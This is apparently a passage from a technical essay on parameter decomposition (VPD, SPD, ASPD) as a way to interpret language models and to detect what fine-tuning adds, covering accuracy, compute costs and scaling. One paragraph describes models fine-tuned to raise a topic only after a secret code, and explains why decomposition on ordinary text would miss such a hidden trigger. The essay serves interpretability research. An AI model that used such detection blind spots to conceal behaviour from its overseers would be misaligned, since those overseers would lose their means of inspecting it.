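Even with complete data, the remedy fails when subcomponents are redundant, because a decomposition may list only one of two that do the same job. Suppose it lists A and omits B. If fine-tuning then weakens A, the network comes to depend on B, which appears in the new list without a match in the old one. The network already had B and the update didn't change it, so the share $s$ would correctly be zero, but comparing the two lists would wrongly count A as lost and B as gained.

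Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for hidden spares. They ablate a subcomponent in the full model and again in a reduced model that contains only the subcomponents in use. If the divergence rises by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the reduced one, something outside the reduced model is probably compensating for the loss. The test revealed the missed mechanisms mentioned earlier, in their toy transformer and in CSS, but found no sign of a problem in the numpy and pandas decomposition. It works only when the spare compensates almost completely, and it applies to only a small fraction of subcomponents. It also doesn't locate the spare.

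Very rare mechanisms may appear too seldom in the data for a decomposition to find them. If the model uses a mechanism at a fraction $p$ of text positions, the chance that it never appears in $N$ positions is about $e^{-pN}$, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires $N$ to be about $3/p$. For a mechanism that the model uses once in a billion positions, that is three billion positions, and a single appearance would still leave it far below the threshold for an alive subcomponent. Even a mechanism that the model uses once in ten million positions would appear in only about one VPD training batch in 300, so the importance predictor would have little chance to learn when the mechanism matters.

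In the same way, VPD can miss a mechanism that training did add. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model with rank-one updates, so that each copy brings up a particular topic only after a secret code. Guesses based on each copy's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38 out of 5 at identifying the topic. An additional LoRA, trained to make such copies describe their own changes, scored 4.76 without the code. The information is in the weights, but VPD run on ordinary text would give the added component an importance of zero, as if training had added nothing. To find it, researchers would have to include the code in the data, which they could do only if they already knew it, or run the decomposition on text chosen to make the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models differ.

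## How far the methods scale

The argument about what further training adds mostly concerns models with billions of parameters. Parameter decomposition started in early 2025 on toy networks, the smallest with a weight matrix of 10 numbers, and reached a complete small language model, the 67-million-weight transformer, in April 2026. In mid-2026 Vigouroux and Sharkey described it as the largest model with a full decomposition. Two newer approaches work on larger models. One decomposes only what a chosen task uses, and the other drops some of the requirements on components.

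### Toy networks and two sentences in GPT-2

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that lists APD among its papers, reports that even APD's toy results needed a lot of tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes its test networks as "slightly larger and more complex" than those APD could handle.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs adapted SPD to transformers. SPD's importance predictors use information from one position at a time. Christensen and Riggs gave each predictor input from the other positions through a small attention network, as VPD later did when decomposing a much larger transformer.

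The first test used a toy transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A marker token appears twice in each sequence, once at a random place and once at the end, and the network must output the token that followed the first marker. This takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the marker receives the information that it follows the marker. In the second layer, the final position finds that token and copies it. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the copied token's identity. That matrix should need more than one direction because the network has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed network reproduced the original's output almost perfectly.

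Christensen and Riggs then decomposed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Suppressing two directions tied to Bryant's name, or one tied to "Woods", made the model much less likely to predict the right sport and had little effect on the other sentence.

With so little data, most subcomponents are idle, and training can use them to build a new, smaller circuit that happens to give the right answers. To discourage this, Christensen and Riggs replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so the decomposed layers had to work alongside original ones. But two sentences still don't determine how a subcomponent responds to other text. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the study also didn't measure how well the decomposition withstands adversarial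 ablation.

### A complete small model

The transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD has 67 million weights. They decomposed 24 matrices, which contain 28 million of these weights. The rest convert tokens into vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were alive at the end. An average token uses 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%. Each subcomponent consists of at most 3,840 numbers, so an average token uses fewer than 800,000 numbers in place of the 28 million weights.

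The four layers have 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 alive subcomponents, although VPD allowed the same maximum number in each.

How well these parts stand in for the model depends on what one does with the unimportant ones:

| Version of the model, without residuals | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
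| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column converts the masked model's loss into training compute. It gives the percentage of the original model's total training compute that had been used when the original reached the same loss. The original trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 8% means that the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8,000 steps. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a difference of 0.01 corresponds to 18% of the compute.

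A loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 means that the masked model assigns about 27% less probability to the correct next token, on geometric average. The compute measure somewhat overstates how well the masked model does, because the original model's learning rate was still high after 8,000 steps. A run planned to be that short would have lowered the rate by then and probably reached a better loss.

Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues found one figure for comparison, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8% to 27% is for a whole model, though a very small one, and the comparison assumes that training was about equally compute-efficient for both models.

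Transcoders trained to match the final output can reach a lower loss than VPD. One set that replaced all four MLPs raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD, but only when the transcoders received the intact model's activations, as they had during their own training. When each one instead received the output of the replaced layers before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every arrangement tested. This stability matters more than a slightly lower loss when comparing a model before and after training, because training changes what the later layers receive.

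The gap in loss limits what a before-and-after test could detect. The components already miss an amount of predictive skill that took most of pretraining to acquire, and fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of pretraining's compute, so they could easily miss a new ability too. Before asking which components are new, researchers would have to check that the masked version of the fine-tuned model still has the ability.

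### What the decomposition cost

VPD trained for 400,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 13.1 billion tokens. The model had trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of the same length, or 52.4 billion tokens. The decomposition therefore used a quarter as many training tokens as the model.

It took far more computation per token, however. At each step VPD runs the original model, trains the 540-million-weight importance predictor, and runs the masked model once with random masks and three times with adversarial ones. The masked model is also bigger than the original, because its 38,912 subcomponents consist of 121 million numbers in place of 28 million weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey give rules for counting the arithmetic, in which a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass. Applied to the published settings, these rules give roughly the following:

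| Step | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|
| Training the original model | 0.42 |
| Decomposition: running the original model | 0.14 |
| Decomposition: training the importance predictor | 3.3 |
| Decomposition: one pass with random masks | 1.0 |
| Decomposition: three passes with adversarial masks | 2.9 |
| Decomposition: total | 7.4 |

Decomposing the model took about 18 times as much arithmetic per token as training it. It used a quarter as many tokens, so it took between four and five times as much compute in total.

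This also excludes failed attempts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to readjust six settings for a new model, and three of them (the weight on importance and the learning rates of the decomposition and of the adversary) usually need extensive tuning. They also think deeper models may need more adversarial steps, each of which requires another pass through the masked model.

### Decomposing only what a task uses

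Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the cost with the targeted decomposition whose numpy and pandas edits served as a test case earlier. It trains on two streams of text. The target data contain the behaviour of interest, and the non-target data are ordinary text of the kind the model trained on. Each weight matrix becomes

$$W' = \sum_i m_i\, u_i v_i^\top + m_\Delta \Big( W - \sum_i u_i v_i^\top \Big),$$

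where the expression in brackets is the residual component, now a catch-all for everything the subcomponents leave out.

On target data, an adversary can remove any amount of the residual, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On non-target data (ordinary text), the residual stays fully on ($m_\Delta = 1$), and the network may use the subcomponents as well. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of data. A mechanism that only ordinary text uses therefore incurs the least penalty if it stays in the residual, which is not penalized. The ordinary text also constrains the subcomponents in directions that the target data never exercise.

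In the compressed-computation network, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 inputs and recovered exactly three subcomponents in the neurons' input matrix. They could allocate as few as five subcomponents per matrix, while a full decomposition needs at least 100, and training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

The CSS decomposition of the 67-million-weight transformer used about 7% of the compute of the full one, mainly because it took an eighth as many steps and had a far smaller importance predictor. That is still about a third of the compute used to train the model, by the estimate above. On CSS text, the decomposition used about 90 subcomponents per token, and its divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45. The full decomposition's divergence was 0.93 in its standard evaluation, but that was on general text, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

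Some of the 1,638 subcomponents were surprisingly specific. One in the last layer is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents worsened the model's predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

The largest model in the study is the 12-block transformer used for the "np" and "pd" swap. Excluding embeddings, it has about three times as many weights as VPD had decomposed. The run used roughly 250 million tokens of ordinary text, 2% of what VPD needed, but it only had to explain two short prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the model tiny by the standards of leading systems and warn that larger ones may bring problems they can't foresee.

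Targeting partly suits a before-and-after test, because researchers know which tasks the trained model has become better at and can target those tasks. But the old model's dormant mechanisms stay hidden in the residual.

### Components tied to activations

In their announcement of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao and colleagues disagree, arguing that VPD's training signal is too indirect for deep models because it is based on a subcomponent's effect on the final output, many layers later.

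Their alternative, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns from the output of the matrix itself. A sparse autoencoder finds features in the residual stream, and each feature switches one weight component on or off. If $x$ is the matrix's input and $y$ its output, ASPD approximates $y$ by

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c \text{ on}} u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

and minimises

$$\|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda\, \|r - \hat{r}\|^2,$$

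where $r$ is the residual stream vector and $\hat{r}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. On average 32 components are on at each token.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion). To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

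| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with an added loss on the matrix's output, same threshold | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

VPD did little better than guessing on the two larger models. Its components were also redundant on Gemma, where the sets of tokens on which two components were active had an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

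This result is a warning about VPD, but it is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Cao and colleagues, who developed a rival method, ran VPD with the same learning rate and the same weight on importance for all three models, although VPD's developers say these settings are among those that need the most tuning. Cao and colleagues also allowed 24,576 subcomponents for the GPT-2 matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues had used 3,072 for a matrix of the same shape, and they advise against allowing more than about twice the number needed. The runs also used 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. Adjusting the weight on importance automatically to reach a target sparsity hardly changed the scores, so that setting alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

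The comparison also can't isolate the effect of model size, because it used a different kind of matrix from each model: an MLP input matrix from GPT-2, an MLP output matrix from Gemma and an attention output matrix from Qwen. VPD normally decomposes all of a model's matrices together. When it decomposes only one matrix in a deep model, ablating pieces of that matrix may change the final output very little, which would leave VPD with a weak signal. Decomposing the whole model might avoid this problem, but nobody has published such a decomposition for a model of this size.

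Another reason the odd-one-out test favours ASPD is that it looks at when a component is on. In ASPD, this depends on a sparse autoencoder feature, and such features tend to be interpretable whatever weights they switch on. Cao and colleagues also tested the weights directly by subtracting components from the matrix and measuring which features of its output changed. On Qwen, ASPD's edits aimed at a single feature were 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random components, while VPD's were no better than random. But only about 5% of the total change from ASPD's edits fell on the intended feature.

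### What ASPD gives up

ASPD doesn't require its components to sum to the original matrix, and its training never checks that the unused ones can be removed in any combination. The claim that parameter components are a network's own mechanisms depends on the components meeting both conditions. The expert networks and the lookup table showed why the removal condition matters.

Cao and colleagues left the requirements out because adding them made the results worse. On Qwen, the transcoder's score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when its components had to sum to the matrix, and to 0.22 when they had to tolerate random ablation. The effects on VPD were mixed. They still believe the ablation requirement provides important properties, such as being able to edit components independently, but say that building it into ASPD would take considerable work.

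The drop in scores could be evidence that the requirements are too strict for real networks, but it could equally mean that interpretable pieces are easier to find when they don't have to be pieces of the network. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

ASPD scales well. Cao and colleagues trained it jointly on all 72 matrices in GPT-2 small's layers, using 442,368 components, 2 billion tokens and four graphics processors. They looked for a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The components matched the functions that earlier research had assigned to particular attention heads. Removing one pair of components from the query and key matrices largely stopped a head from attending to the repeated name. Some components were less specific than expected, such as one for tokens that follow any name rather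 than tokens that follow "John".

However, ASPD is a poor substitute for VPD for detecting new components. The check that identifies dormant mechanisms measures what share of a component's strength came from the update, which makes sense only if the component is part of the new weights. ASPD doesn't guarantee this. A component could appear in the new list because the autoencoder's features shifted, even if the matrix didn't change.

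### Other routes to larger models

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices and treats the coordinates between them as the units of a circuit. Its experiments include single matrices from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and 48 matrices of GPT-2 small, with VPD among the baselines.

Researchers at Goodfire have made a more radical proposal. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that individual MLP neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread its main evidence for superposition.

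If he is right, researchers wouldn't need to learn a decomposition of the MLP layers, and runs with different random seeds could not produce different parts. But the number of neurons is fixed before training starts, so further training could never add a neuron. A "new component" would have to mean a neuron whose function had changed, which would be a different test, closer to a test for rewiring. Attention matrices would still need a different method.

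### What a test on a large model would need

A before-and-after comparison with VPD takes at least four decompositions: one of the old model, one of the trained model, a second of the old model with a different seed, and one of the old model after a little more ordinary training. At VPD's published settings, that would take about 18 times as much compute as the model's original training. This is practical for a model with 67 million weights, but hardly for one that cost millions of dollars to train.

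Decomposition might take less compute relative to training as models grow. Nobody knows how many tokens a larger decomposition needs, but if 13 billion were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model, each run would take about 120 times as much compute as the published one, which is far less than several times the compute used to train that model. However, an importance predictor eight times the size of the model would have about 64 billion weights. Vigouroux and Sharkey also note that large models have no known correct answer to guide the engineering.

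Accuracy would also have to improve, especially for models that reason at length, because per-token divergences add up as a model writes an answer. VPD's divergence under random masks is about 0.24 per token, so the total over a 1,000-token answer would be around 240. Keeping that total below 1 would require a per-token divergence below 0.001. VPD has also been trained only on sequences of 512 tokens, which is shorter than many of the answers rewarded in reinforcement learning.

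A design that needs less compute would decompose only the trained model, with the new ability as the target, and calculate what share of each subcomponent's strength came from the update. This design is pieced together from published methods. It needs one targeted decomposition and the difference between the weights before and after training, and it avoids matching lists from different seeds. It would separate parts that training left alone from parts that it built or changed, but it couldn't tell new parts from rewired ones. Narrow target data could also cause an old mechanism and a new one to end up in the same subcomponent, whose share would then fall between 0 and 1, as it would for an old mechanism that training had strengthened.
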